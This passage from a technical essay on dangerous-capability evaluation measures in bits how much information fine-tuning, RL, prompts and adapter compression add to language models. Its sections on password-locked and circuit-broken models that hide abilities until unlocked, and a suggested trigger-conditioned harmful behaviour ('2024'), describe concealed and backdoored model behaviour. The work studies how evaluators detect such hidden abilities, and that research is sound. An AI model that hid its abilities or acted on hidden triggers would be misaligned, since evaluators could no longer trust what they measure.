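| 4 | 71.8 | 86.7 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| 256 | 80.5 | 88.2 | 60.4 | 67.1 |

The 256-parameter adapter added about 16 points on each test with random draws, but only 0.2 and 3.1 points with greedy decoding. The untrained model with greedy decoding also outscored the 256-parameter adapter with random draws. Small adapters may therefore mostly make the model less likely to pick improbable tokens, which changing one decoding setting can do without training. Larger adapters do more than this. A LoRA adapter with 81 million parameters raised the model's score on MATH-500 to 72.0% with random draws, well above the untrained model's greedy score.

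Morris and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that the model already has the knowledge and only its style needs to change. Very few parameters may be enough to make a model write longer answers, which often improves its mathematics. In their experiments, adapters with more parameters tended to produce longer answers. One could test this explanation by asking the untrained model to write answers of the same length.

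Qwen's pretraining data may also have included some of the test problems, or very similar ones. Morris and colleagues mention this, and Thinking Machines Lab used Llama for its main RL experiments because Qwen's pretraining data is known to improve its mathematics. If a model has memorised solutions, a few bits might be enough to make it recite them. The ability to produce those answers would be latent, but the test would provide little evidence about reasoning. Using problems written after the model's pretraining would avoid this.

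The weaker results on Llama fit the contamination explanation, but Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that TinyLoRA's small random selection of directions probably lacked a useful one, which is a simpler explanation. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO with up to four parameters changed scores on GSM8K and MATH-500 by at most 1.9 points. A rank-32 LoRA adapter raised the greedy GSM8K score by 18.9 points, so the model could evidently improve. Failure with a tiny adapter is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

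*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also argues that RL selects among things a model can already do. For four pairs of models before and after RL, a rank-32 adapter trained to imitate the RL-trained model on just 100 problems matched its accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. These adapters have 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the model, which would still be about 19 to 34 million for a 7-billion-parameter model. Imitation provides a much richer signal than a reward, because the adapter learns from the RL-trained model's probabilities for every possible next token. The result supports the idea that RL makes a fairly simple change but does not show that the change takes few bits.

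Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA to a robot-control model, using up to a few hundred parameters to change how high the robot carries an object.

### 208 bits or 90,000

Thirteen coefficients at 16 bits each take 208 bits. In the GSM8K experiment, the model wrote four answers to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so the rewards supplied at most

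$$7{,}500 \times 4 \times 3 = 90{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

The adapter's size is the tighter limit, since the rewards could have supplied more than 400 times as many bits as it can hold. Morris and colleagues also tried seven learning rates and kept the best, a choice that can carry at most $\log_2 7$, or 2.8 bits. A receiver doesn't need the learning rate to use the finished adapter, but adding those bits to the file would bring the total to only 211 bits.

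The rewards supplied fewer than 90,000 bits. If the model is right 90% of the time, each reward carries 0.47 bits on average, for a total of about 42,000 bits. Many rewards also had no effect, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers with identical scores. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained the Instruct model on harder problems, 73% of groups had identical scores, compared with the 20% they would expect if answers to the same problem were independent.

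For a large adapter, the rewards set a tighter limit on the information supplied than the adapter's size does. Full fine-tuning of this model changes 7.6 billion numbers, which take up about 122 billion bits. But as with demonstrations, a sender can transmit the training signal instead of the weights. If both computers carry out the calculations identically, a receiver with the problems and the random seed can generate the same answers and needs only the rewards, at most 90,000 bits (11 kilobytes), to reproduce the fine-tuned model.

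These figures also show that the channel argument does not by itself explain why RL did better than SFT with 13 parameters. If each GSM8K solution has 150 tokens at one bit per token, the demonstrations supply about 1.1 million bits. That is more than the rewards supply, but both signals far exceed the adapter's 208 bits. The explanation must therefore involve which bits end up in the adapter, as in Morris and colleagues' argument about noise. Another possible cause is that SFT makes the model imitate someone else's solutions, whereas RL reinforces its own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently if the model generated the demonstrations itself.

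The 208-bit limit is stronger evidence that the adapter isn't simply storing answers when the gain is larger. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, a gain of 15 points means about 200 more correct answers. Storing them at roughly 10 bits each would take about 2,000 bits, far more than the adapter can hold. A gain of 0.4 points means only about five more correct answers, which would fit in about 50 bits.

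### Searching without gradients

When an adapter has only a few parameters, one can try different values and see which work best. Kulkarni and colleagues did this with Bayesian optimisation, a search method suited to problems where each trial takes a lot of compute and gives a noisy result. They loaded each candidate adapter into the model and counted how many of 256 training problems it solved, with one attempt at each. They then used a statistical model to estimate the scores of untried values and the uncertainty of those estimates, and chose the next candidate based on both.

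On four base models from different developers, adapters with one to four parameters found this way scored higher on average than those trained by GRPO, by 0.6 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and 0.3 to 1.3 points on MATH-500 (with random draws). The search took about 30% as much computation as GRPO. The advantage had mostly disappeared by eight parameters on Qwen2.5-7B, and with 64 or 256 parameters the search did worse than GRPO on average.

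The search also used far less information about the grader than a typical GRPO run does. A count from 0 to 256 carries at most about 8 bits, so the roughly 500 trials in a run supplied at most 4,000 bits, compared with up to 101,000 for GRPO. That was evidently enough for an adapter with four 16-bit parameters (64 bits in total). Gradients become more useful as the number of parameters grows, because each gradient indicates how to change every parameter at once.

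The search produced its largest gain on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. With two parameters, it raised the greedy GSM8K score from 41.5% to 68.8%, averaged over three runs, whereas GRPO added only 3 points. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute part of the search's gain to stopping a loop in which the untrained model repeats itself. This is a clear case of elicitation, because the model could already solve many of these problems and an unrelated fault was lowering its score.

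Picking the best of hundreds of noisy scores can also produce an illusory gain. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each trial's score had a standard error of about 3 points. When the search used four parameters, the estimated gain in training score was 2.3 points, but the chosen adapters scored 0.4 points lower than the untrained model on GSM8K and 1.0 lower on MATH-500. The same can happen whenever an evaluator tries many prompts or adapters and reports the best score without checking it on new problems.

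### What each kind of training leaves in the weights

The channel argument gives an upper bound on the information a reward can supply, not the amount that ends up in the adapter. Tan and colleagues measured that amount by training the same rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with SFT and with GRPO. Both methods made three passes over the same 2,000 three-digit addition problems, and GRPO sampled eight answers to each problem. The untrained model solved 77% of new problems. After training, SFT reached 93.5% to 96.0% and GRPO reached 94.0%, so the adapters being compared are about equally accurate.

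Tan and colleagues calculated how many bits each adapter saved in encoding the training answers, and subtracted the saving on the same number of unseen answers. What remains is specific to the training examples, apart from any difference in difficulty between the two sets. To correct for that difference, they took the same measurement on adapters trained on other addition problems:

| Training | Extra bits saved on training answers | Same figure for adapters trained on other problems | Specific to the training examples |
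|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 215 | 22 | about 193 |
| GRPO | 113 | 55 | about 57 |

SFT stored roughly three times as much, though both amounts are small. Even 193 bits is about a tenth of a bit per training example. The correction is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 36 bits for SFT across the three runs.

A second experiment tested whether the adapters would store arbitrary facts. Most of the training questions asked for a detail from a made-up personnel record in the prompt. Tan and colleagues added some questions about secret codes, with answers that appeared only as training targets, so a model could answer them only from memory. Both methods trained the model to answer the ordinary questions perfectly, but the SFT adapters stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60% of those in eight-digit ones, while the GRPO adapters stored none.

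GRPO can learn a code only if the model happens to write it. An eight-digit code contains 26.4 bits, so a random guess would be right about once in 90 million attempts, and GRPO never sampled a correct one. It sampled 1,536 answers for each of the two-digit codes that appeared most often in training, and between 0 and 10 answers per code were correct. The average codelength of these codes fell only from 9.1 to 8.9 bits, still worse than the 6.6 bits of a random guess among two-digit codes.

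The limit of one bit per answer explains the result for the eight-digit codes better than for the two-digit ones. A single rewarded guess is enough, in principle, to identify a two-digit code. Yet even the code that the model guessed correctly ten times became only 0.48 bits shorter to encode. The rewards had supplied the information, but GRPO training stored little of it in the model. One reason may be that Tan and colleagues ran GRPO with a tenth of SFT's learning rate and a penalty for moving away from the original model. These settings are standard, but the model might have learned more with different ones.

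On the addition task, by contrast, the model already wrote the right answer in most of its attempts. The reward for each right answer was one bit, but the update made the whole answer more likely, as training on a demonstration would. GRPO can therefore store an answer much longer than one bit if the model often produces it. This doesn't violate the channel argument, because the text of the answer came from the model itself and the argument limits only what the weights can learn about the grader.

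The source of the information matters when an evaluator uses RL to look for dangerous knowledge. If a model states a specific eight-digit number after a few hundred rewarded attempts, the number was almost certainly in its weights already, whereas after SFT it could have come from the training data. The inference is weaker for skills, because a grader can reward partial progress, and each improvement makes the model more likely to write answers that it would almost never have written before. A long run can also supply many bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained by RL without demonstrations, wrote 5.3 million answers in training, so by Thinking Machines Lab's count it could have received as many as 5.3 million bits from its rewards.

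## Compressing a trained adapter until the gain disappears

A 13-parameter adapter is small by design, but most adapters have millions of parameters, and the gain may depend on only a fraction of the detail in them. To estimate that fraction, one can store a trained adapter at lower and lower precision until the gain disappears. The size of the smallest file that still produces the gain is an estimate of how much information the adapter supplies to the frozen model.

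### One bit per weight

Researchers first compressed fine-tuned models in this way to save storage. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the frozen weights from the fine-tuned ones and keeps only the sign of each difference. It multiplies all the signs in a matrix by one number, initially the average size of the differences in that matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then takes 16.8 million bits plus that number. A short round of training adjusts the multipliers to match the compressed model's logits to those of the fine-tuned model on 800 passages of ordinary web text.

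For the chat version of Llama-2-7B, this replaced a 13.48-gigabyte model with a 1.24-gigabyte difference. The file is larger than a sixteenth of the original because the method leaves the token embeddings uncompressed. On GSM8K, the frozen model scored 13.6%, the chat model scored 22.7%, and the frozen model with the compressed difference scored 20.2%, so compression kept 73% of the gain. On a test of truthfulness it kept 94%.

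Storing a weight difference exactly takes far more space. A lossless method in *ULPack* (2026) compressed the weight changes in a fine-tuned GPT-2 from 343 megabytes to 227, or about 21 bits per weight. If one bit per weight is nearly enough to preserve behaviour, most of those 21 bits don't affect it.

The differences can also be compressed below one bit per weight. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) describes a method that rounds them to 4 bits each and then discards 95% of them at random. For three fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, this left 0.2 bits per weight and an average score of 45.6, compared with 45.4 before compression. The 0.2 bits cover only the surviving values. Listing their positions would take another 0.29 bits per weight, unless the receiver can regenerate the random choice from a seed.

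These results may not hold for models with much more fine-tuning. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) applied BitDelta to five recent models and found that BitDelta lost 56% of the gain on average. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on datasets of 100,000 to 14 million maths examples. The average weight change was more than four times as large with the biggest dataset as with the smallest, and the older compression methods did worse as the changes grew.

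Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that even one bit per weight can take up far more space than the training data. They write that one-bit results "understate" the information fine-tuning adds, but their comparison implies that such results overstate it.

The shape of an update is no better as a guide, because an update can have much of its size concentrated in a few directions without coming from a specific and useful lesson. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on instructions, Wikipedia articles, code, and Wikipedia articles with their words in random order. The scrambled articles contained little to learn beyond word frequencies, yet they produced the most concentrated update. On average, its strongest direction held 9.0% of the squared size of the change to a matrix, compared with 4.2% for instructions.

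### Measuring what survives

David and colleagues compress LoRA adapters and measure the effect on the gain. Let $L_0$ be the frozen model's loss on held-out examples, $L_{\text{raw}}$ the loss with the original adapter, and $L_r$ the loss after compressing the adapter to $r$ bits per value. The retained gain is

$$\text{Retain}(r) = \frac{L_0 - L_r}{L_0 - L_{\text{raw}}}.$$

It is 0 if the compressed adapter does no better than the frozen model and 1 if it does as well as the original adapter. The behavioral rate is the lowest measured rate that keeps a chosen share $\tau$ of the gain, usually 90%:

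$$R^*(\tau) = \min\{r : \text{Retain}(r) \ge \tau\}.$$

If the frozen model has a loss of 1.0 and the original adapter lowers it to 0.6, a compressed version must reach 0.64 or less.

To get $r$, David and colleagues save the compressed adapter, including everything needed to decode it, and divide the file size by the number of values in the original adapter. They then load the saved adapter into the frozen model and test the model. At one bit per value and above, their code rounds the entries in each row of LoRA's two matrices to a few evenly spaced levels. To go lower, it also removes some of the adapter's rank directions, each of which is a column of $B$ and the matching row of $A$. For example, keeping 8 of 16 directions at one bit per entry gives about 0.52 bits per original value. They test models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. They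 train each adapter once and do not retrain it after compression.

On Mistral-7B, a rank-16 adapter trained on worked maths solutions raised the GSM8K score by 61.5 points. Several codes gave these results:

| Code | Bits per value | Relative weight error | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 4 bits | 3.39 | 0.11 | 101% |
| Uniform, 2 bits | 1.97 | 0.31 | 99% |
| Uniform, 1 bit | 1.02 | 0.56 | 86% |
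| Adaptive, may drop rows | 0.98 | 0.54 | 3% |
| Coarse rounding that allows zeros | 0.63 | 0.88 | 61% |

The adaptive code chooses the precision of each row to minimise the error in the weights. Its error was slightly lower than that of the uniform one-bit code (0.54 against 0.56), but it kept 3% of the gain, while the uniform code kept 86%. The adaptive code saved bits by deleting rows that contributed little to the weight error but strongly affected the model's behaviour. A version that had to keep every row also kept 86%.

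Weight error counts errors in all directions equally, but the loss is much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Near a minimum, an error $e$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{\top}He$, where $H$ is the curvature. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, an error of 0.5 in the first direction raises the loss by about 12.5, while an error of 1 in the second raises it by only about 0.5. Damage also varied by layer and was greatest when precision was reduced in the last third of the layers, although the weight changes there were about the same size as elsewhere.

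### The same data on different models

David and colleagues measured the rates of three datasets on seven frozen models. XBRL tagging, the task of labelling items in financial reports, had the lowest rate on six of the models, and maths had the lowest on Qwen2.5-7B. The order of the datasets therefore depends on the model and cannot be predicted from the data alone.

Keeping 90% of the maths gain took 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model specialised in mathematics. Donoway and colleagues expect a latent ability to require less information than a new one. If the behavioral rate measured that information, mathematics would be more latent in the general model than in the specialist. This is hard to believe, since Alibaba pretrained the specialist on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text (*Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, 2024).

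Part of the explanation may be that each model has a different target loss. Suppose training lowers the general model's loss from 1.0 to 0.5 and the specialist's from 0.6 to 0.5. To keep 90% of its gain, the general model has to reach 0.55, while the specialist has to reach 0.51. The specialist could reach 0.55 with half of its gain. The more a model can already do, the more its remaining gain may consist of fine detail, which coarse compression destroys first. A fair comparison would use the number of bits each model needs to reach the same loss.

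The loss also covers every token of the worked solutions, so some of the adapter's bits may encode their style rather than mathematics. A model specialised in maths presumably already has a firm style for writing solutions, and replacing it might take more bits than teaching a style to a model without one.

David and colleagues tried to predict the rate before training from the examples' gradients in the frozen model. A statistic summarizing the size and variety of these gradients ranked datasets well on Mistral-7B (rank correlation 0.92) and moderately well on Qwen2.5-7B (0.59). After they had fixed their choice of statistic, the correlations on three further sets of measurements were −0.1, −0.4 and 0.1.

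### A rate that follows shrinkage

When David and colleagues trained on more distinct maths problems for the same number of steps, the rate rose, as it should if it measures information. Other results fit this interpretation badly. Training for 16 times as many steps on the same examples lowered the rate but hardly changed the gain.

They also ran a test in which they knew how much information the training data contained. They taught a model arbitrary labels for 128 made-up items. Each label was one of 16, so each independent choice supplied 4 bits. They varied how many choices were independent to make datasets containing 4 to 512 bits. A prequential code ranked the datasets correctly, though its estimates were 1.1 to 3.5 times the true figures. The behavioral rates followed no simple order.

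A better predictor of the rate is how far one can shrink the finished update before the gain disappears. Let $\alpha_{90}$ be the smallest factor by which one can multiply the uncompressed update and still keep 90% of the gain. One-bit coding also shrinks an update along its original direction, by a factor $\gamma$ that one can calculate from the weights. Keeping a share $p$ of the rank directions at one bit then acts roughly like multiplying the whole update by $p\gamma$, and takes about $p$ bits per value. The gain survives as long as $p\gamma$ is at least $\alpha_{90}$, so

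$$R^*(0.90) \approx \frac{\alpha_{90}}{\gamma}.$$

If an update keeps its gain at a quarter of its size and $\gamma$ is 0.6, the predicted rate is 0.42 bits per value. The rule's typical error was 0.068 bits per value for 42 adapters on five models that played no part in choosing it. David and colleagues caution that they had already measured these adapters' rates when they formulated the rule.

This makes a low rate ambiguous. The update may contain little information, or training may have moved the weights much further than necessary in a useful direction, leaving room to shrink them. The second possibility would explain why longer training lowered the rate. It also means two evaluators with the same model and data could get different rates by choosing different learning rates.

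### Repairing a damaged adapter

Compression can even improve an adapter. David and colleagues replaced the worked explanation for each maths problem in a training set with one from a different problem, but kept the correct answer. Training an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on this data lowered the model's GSM8K score from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they removed half of the adapter's rank directions and stored the rest at one bit, the score rose to 82.9%. An adapter trained on the correct explanations scored 83.2% before compression.

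The damaged update may point in a partly useful direction but go too far. If performance follows a parabola as the update is scaled up, peaking at 30% of full size, then any version below 60% beats the frozen model, while the full update does much worse than it. BitDelta may have had a similar effect on the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, where fine-tuning had lowered the GSM8K score from 37.8% to 32.8%. The compressed version scored 38.8% before Liu and colleagues adjusted the multipliers.

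Controls on the corrupted Qwen adapters show that shrinkage explains much of the recovery but not all of it:

| What remains of the adapter | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Everything, 16 bits | 23.8% |
| Everything, scaled down to the size of the strongest direction | 23.9% |
| Strongest direction, 16 bits | 42.8% |
| Everything, 1 bit | 65.1% |
| Random projection to rank 1, 16 bits | 80.1% |
| Strongest direction, 1 bit | 83.2% |

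Shrinking the strongest direction without rounding it recovered most of the accuracy that one-bit coding did, though the rounded version did slightly better at equal size. Scaling down the whole update had almost no effect, perhaps because the strongest direction accounts for most of the update's size, so the scaling changed little. The result also depends on which directions remain. When David and colleagues tested different groups of directions at full precision, the strongest ones were harmful and those in the middle helped.

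Training a small adapter from the start worked less well than compressing a larger one. After compression to one direction at one bit, adapters trained at rank 1 scored about 60%, while those trained at ranks 2 to 16 scored 78% to 81%. The compressed files are all the same length, so training within the same size limit may fail to find a short message even when one exists.

The repaired adapter can hardly have learned to solve the problems from explanations that belonged to other problems. It probably learned the form of a worked solution, which suggests that its five-point gain over the frozen model came mostly from latent ability.

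David and colleagues also report that the repaired adapter generalises better than a clean adapter, trained on correct explanations. On harder mathematics, the repaired adapter kept 97% of the frozen model's accuracy, compared with 44% for the clean one. Much of this difference may be due to format. The clean adapter scored 1.1% on high-school mathematics questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%. The test allowed only 32 tokens to name a letter, and the adapter had presumably started writing out a solution. On MATH-500, which allowed 1,024 tokens, the clean adapter scored 49.5%, against 58.5% for the frozen model and 59.0% for the repaired adapter.

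### Sixteen million bits or 208

A rate per value can make a large message look small. The rank-32 adapter that Kulkarni and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-7B has 81 million parameters, so a rank-16 adapter has about 40 million. The total sizes for the maths gain are then:

| Adapter | Bits per value | Total bits | File size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 16 | 640 million | 80 MB |
| 90% of the gain, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.03 | 41 million | 5 MB |
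| 90% of the gain, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | 16 million | 2 MB |

The adapter that Morris and colleagues trained by RL on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B takes up 208 bits. The compressed adapter is about 80,000 times as large, although both adapters are for mathematics and their base models are closely related.

The two figures are compatible because each is an upper bound on the shortest description of a different gain. Morris and colleagues aimed for correct final answers, and their model may have had little left to gain. David and colleagues trained on demonstrations and required the compressed adapter to keep 90% of the improvement in predicting whole solutions, including wording that doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

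How the adapters were trained matters at least as much. Morris and colleagues allowed training to change only 13 numbers, whereas ordinary LoRA training can change all 40 million. Many different updates would produce nearly the same behaviour, and nothing in the ordinary training objective favours one with a short description. Compressing the adapter afterwards can discard detail from the update that training found, but can't replace that update with a different, much shorter one.

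The compression method also sets a minimum file size. The smallest version of the Qwen2.5-7B adapter that David and colleagues describe keeps one direction at one bit per value, and its file still takes 0.40 megabytes, or 3.2 million bits. The file would be no smaller if the fine-tune had taught the model only one yes-or-no fact.

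## Whether bits should decide when a gain counts as latent ability

File sizes and codelengths give a verdict on latent ability only with a rule for how short is short enough. The measures described so far suggest one: a gain counts as elicited if some message that produces it is short compared with what the task would take without the model. Let $C(T_\delta)$ be the task's complexity at score $\delta$, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues define as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score without the model's weights. Let $b$ be the number of bits that the intervention adds to a program that already runs the frozen model. The rule is then

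$$\frac{b}{C(T_\delta)} \le \varepsilon$$

for a small share $\varepsilon$ chosen in advance, such as 1%.

For the French vocabulary test, the ratio of the 320-bit prompt to the 50,000-bit answer key is 0.6%, so the prompt counts as elicitation. A prompt that contains the answer key has a ratio of 100%. The letter-shifting cipher takes about as many bits to describe with the model as without it, so its ratio is close to 100% and even a very short message doesn't count as elicitation.

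### What the rule gets right

Bits make different kinds of intervention comparable. Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only one demonstration to unlock their password-locked models on tasks with long answers, but a few hundred on a multiple-choice exam. They suggest that a full written response is more informative than an option letter, and a rough conversion supports this. Three hundred answers to four-option questions carry at most 600 bits, while one 300-token demonstration carries about 300 bits at one bit per token, so a 300-fold difference in examples becomes a roughly twofold difference in bits.

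The better argument for the rule is that an intervention cannot supply more information than it contains. A message of $b$ bits can take only $2^b$ forms, so it can at most select one of $2^b$ behaviours that the frozen model and the shared software already make possible. We can apply this limit without understanding the weights or trusting the training method.

### New abilities that fit in a paragraph

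Suppose someone invents a word game. Each player names an animal that begins with the last letter of the previous one, and a bird may not follow a fish. The rules take 500 characters, or 4,000 bits as plain text. A program that plays without a language model would need a list of several thousand animals and their kinds, which might take 400,000 bits. The ratio is 1%, so the classification rule counts the ability to play as elicited, although the model had never seen the game.

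In a sense the rule is right, because nearly all the information was in the weights. But the model could not have played without the small part that was new. An evaluator can expose that part by changing the game, for example so that a mammal may not follow a reptile. The old paragraph then stops working, and the model can't work out from its knowledge of animals which version someone has in mind. If there are 1,024 equally natural versions, the weights could not have contained about 10 bits of the message.

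Some new behaviours depend very little on what the model could already do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn to behave harmfully only when "2024" appears in its prompt. For misuse, it hardly matters in such cases whether the ability was latent or supplied by the intervention. If a paragraph is enough to give a model a dangerous ability, everyone who has the model and the paragraph has that ability.

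### Hidden abilities that researchers planted

Password-locked models let one test the rule on cases where the right verdict is "latent". Greenblatt and colleagues counted demonstrations and graded answers instead of bits, but a rough conversion is possible (the password's length is invented):

| Method | Message | Approximate bits | Ability recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | 20 random letters | 94 | Nearly all |
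| Worked examples in the prompt | A few examples | Hundreds | None |
| SFT, long answers | 1 demonstration | 300 | Often most |
| SFT, multiple choice | 300 answers | 600 | Most |
| RL | 32,000 graded answers | Up to 32,000 | Most, on two of three tasks |

The RL method was expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the model answered 640 problems, a grader marked the answers right or wrong, and the model trained on 64 of the best. RL worked only if the model's starting answers were good enough. On mathematics, the weaker model was so poor that the model imitating it produced few right answers to reward. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead locked a model to output random tokens, RL failed completely, although the ability was still in the weights.

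Whether a gain counts as latent ability under this rule therefore depends on which message the evaluator happens to find. If the task took 100,000 bits without the model, the password would give a ratio of 0.1% and the graded answers would give up to 32%.

How researchers add the lock also matters. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it by later fine-tuning. Natural cases may be harder still, because they had trained their models directly on strong performance, which they note may have made the hidden ability unusually easy to bring back.

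In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal activations, to make hidden abilities harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from both these models and ordinary password-locked ones, but steering vectors did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the circuit-broken models. An evaluator who had tried only prompts and steering would have wrongly concluded that these models could not write the code. Combining techniques improved the results, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

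They did not measure their interventions in bits either, but a longer message evidently isn't always more effective. A steering vector for a model with 4,096 activations per layer takes 65,536 bits at 16 bits per activation, more than most prompts take.

If even the shortest possible message that unlocks an ability were long, information about that ability would be missing from the weights. Suppose someone scrambles a model by flipping some of the bits in its weights. If a random-number generator chose which bits to flip, its seed is a short message that is enough to restore the model. If a fair coin toss decided whether to flip each bit and nobody recorded the results, the scrambled weights contain no information about the ability, and restoring it takes as many bits as starting again. In practice, evaluators know only the shortest message they have found, which may not be the shortest possible.

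Two other results from the locked models indicate latent ability without counting bits. Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model on both programming and mathematics, and found that demonstrations in one subject usually unlocked the other, even when each had its own password. A few hundred programs can hardly have taught the model competition mathematics. The researchers also fine-tuned locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, and the trained models outscored Llama-7B, which copying its answers cannot easily explain.

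### Short messages can be hard to find

Greenblatt and colleagues found that guessing passwords helped only when the guess was very close to the real password. The number of bits measures how much information one has to send to the model, but doesn't include the work of finding that information.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, take advantage of this. They first train a large adapter by RL. They then train a TinyLoRA adapter, which can have as few as one parameter, to imitate the resulting model, and round its coefficients. The small adapters kept 84% to 97% of the large ones' accuracy and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. On mathematics, this method gave rewards about 10% higher than training the small adapter directly by RL for the same number of steps, so a better short message existed than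 the one direct training found in that time.

The purpose of the small adapter is to guarantee performance on new problems, using a version of the bound for short codes that also allows for randomly sampled answers. Suppose an adapter of $C$ bits has been tested on its $m$ training problems, with $n$ sampled answers to each. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its accuracy on new problems of the same kind is no more than

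$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

below its accuracy on those training problems. For a 208-bit adapter, 7,500 problems and 16 answers to each, the limit is about 13 percentage points at 95% confidence. The formula contains no term for the large adapter or the computing time, because it covers every possible adapter of that length at once. That makes it a good guarantee against overfitting, but it provides no information about how much effort someone else would need to get the same result.

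### Information outside the count

The count can also be too low because it can leave out information carried by the choice of questions. Excess description length (EDL) counts only the labels, because it assumes the receiver already has the questions. Suppose there are 1,024 possible rules, and each rule has one question whose answer is "yes" under that rule alone. An evaluator who knows the rule can always pick its question. Once the model assigns "yes" a high probability, the label takes almost no bits to encode, and the choice of question supplies all 10 bits needed to identify the rule. The choice of ten training problems from a shared pool of 1,000 can carry 78 bits.

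A software library that someone wrote for the task can carry information in the same way, so it should count in full.

Selection is the most common leak, because nearly everyone tries several prompts, seeds or settings and reports the best. Choosing one of $K$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 K$ bits. If the options are not equally likely, choosing one carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the receiver assigned to it beforehand. These bits add up over repeated choices, so twenty rounds of editing a prompt, each keeping the best of eight versions, can carry 60 bits.

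A few bits of selection can change a score a lot. If 1,024 models guess at random on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, the average model gets 50 right, while the best typically gets about 66. Choosing that model takes 10 bits. Using the same 10 bits to store ten of the answers would raise the expected score only to 55, because guessing would have got about half of them right anyway. The chosen model's expected score on new questions is still 50, so a fresh test removes this kind of gain.

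Selection bits do not always need to be added. If the evaluator tries 64 prompts and sends the best one in full, the prompt's length already accounts for the choice. Choosing among $K$ options adds $\log_2 K$ bits when the receiver is assumed to already have the chosen item, such as a random seed or a standard template.

### The score decides too

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap and that thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits per parameter, that is 160 to 1,600 bits for the first result and at least 16,000 for the second. With a limit of 5,000 bits, the same ability would count as latent if the threshold were half of the gap but not if it were 95%.

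One way to avoid a single threshold is to calculate how many bits each additional correct answer takes. In the experiments of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the roughly 1,400 bits that took Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K produced at least 560 more correct answers. That is no more than 2.5 bits each, well below the roughly 10 bits needed to store an answer, so this gain must have come mostly from the weights. Going from 72.2% to 78.4% added about 82 correct answers and took 1.2 million bits, more than 14,000 per answer. That many bits could have taught the model a good deal, so the bit count doesn't show whether the second gain was latent ability.

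### Counting what the model can reach

Li and Liu define elicitation by what the frozen model can already reach, without measuring the intervention, and they base this criterion on an analogy with free energy in physics. Let $p_0(y)$ be the frozen model's probability of answer $y$, and let $E(y)$ be an "energy" that is low for good answers. Training then looks for a distribution $q$ that minimises

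$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[E(y)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the frozen model. The solution is

$$q^*(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{-E(y)/\beta}.$$

Training of this kind multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its quality. For RL, the energy is the negative of the reward $r$, so the factor is $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose a model has two possible answers, and the right one, which earns a reward of 1, starts out a thousand times less likely than the wrong one, which earns 0. The trained model gives the right answer 13% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$ and 96% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. Training can therefore raise a score sharply just by making an existing answer more common, even though the jump looks like a new ability.

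Li and Liu place behaviours on a scale. It starts with behaviours the frozen model produces regularly, followed by those it produces rarely but would show with enough sampling. Making either kind more frequent is elicitation. The scale then moves to behaviours behind a "barrier", which take a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling cannot sustain, and ends with behaviours that have no support in the model. Reaching either of these takes search, tools or new information, and counts as creation.

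The location of a barrier depends on the help available. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It then completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If a checker marks every step and the model retries each one until it is right, the proof takes about 40 single-step attempts. The checker supplies only about 40 bits, but they make a practically unreachable proof easy.

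This account handles the invented word game better than the bit rule does, since Li and Liu treat new information as a source of creation. It handles the password-locked models less well, because without the password they may almost never write a strong answer, however many samples the evaluator draws. Li and Liu's budget also covers optimisation, so an ability that a single demonstration restores could count as within reach. But a large enough optimisation budget would put nearly everything that training can achieve within reach. Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support has no unique estimator and describe it as a diagnostic concept.

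The two approaches can work together. Raising an answer's probability from 1/1,024 to 1 changes the model's output distribution by 10 bits of KL divergence. If a 300-bit instruction does this on 1,000 unrelated questions, the total change is 10,000 bits. The instruction is far too short to specify each answer separately, so unless some simple rule generates them all, the model must have supplied most of the information that selects them.

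### What the evaluator needs to know

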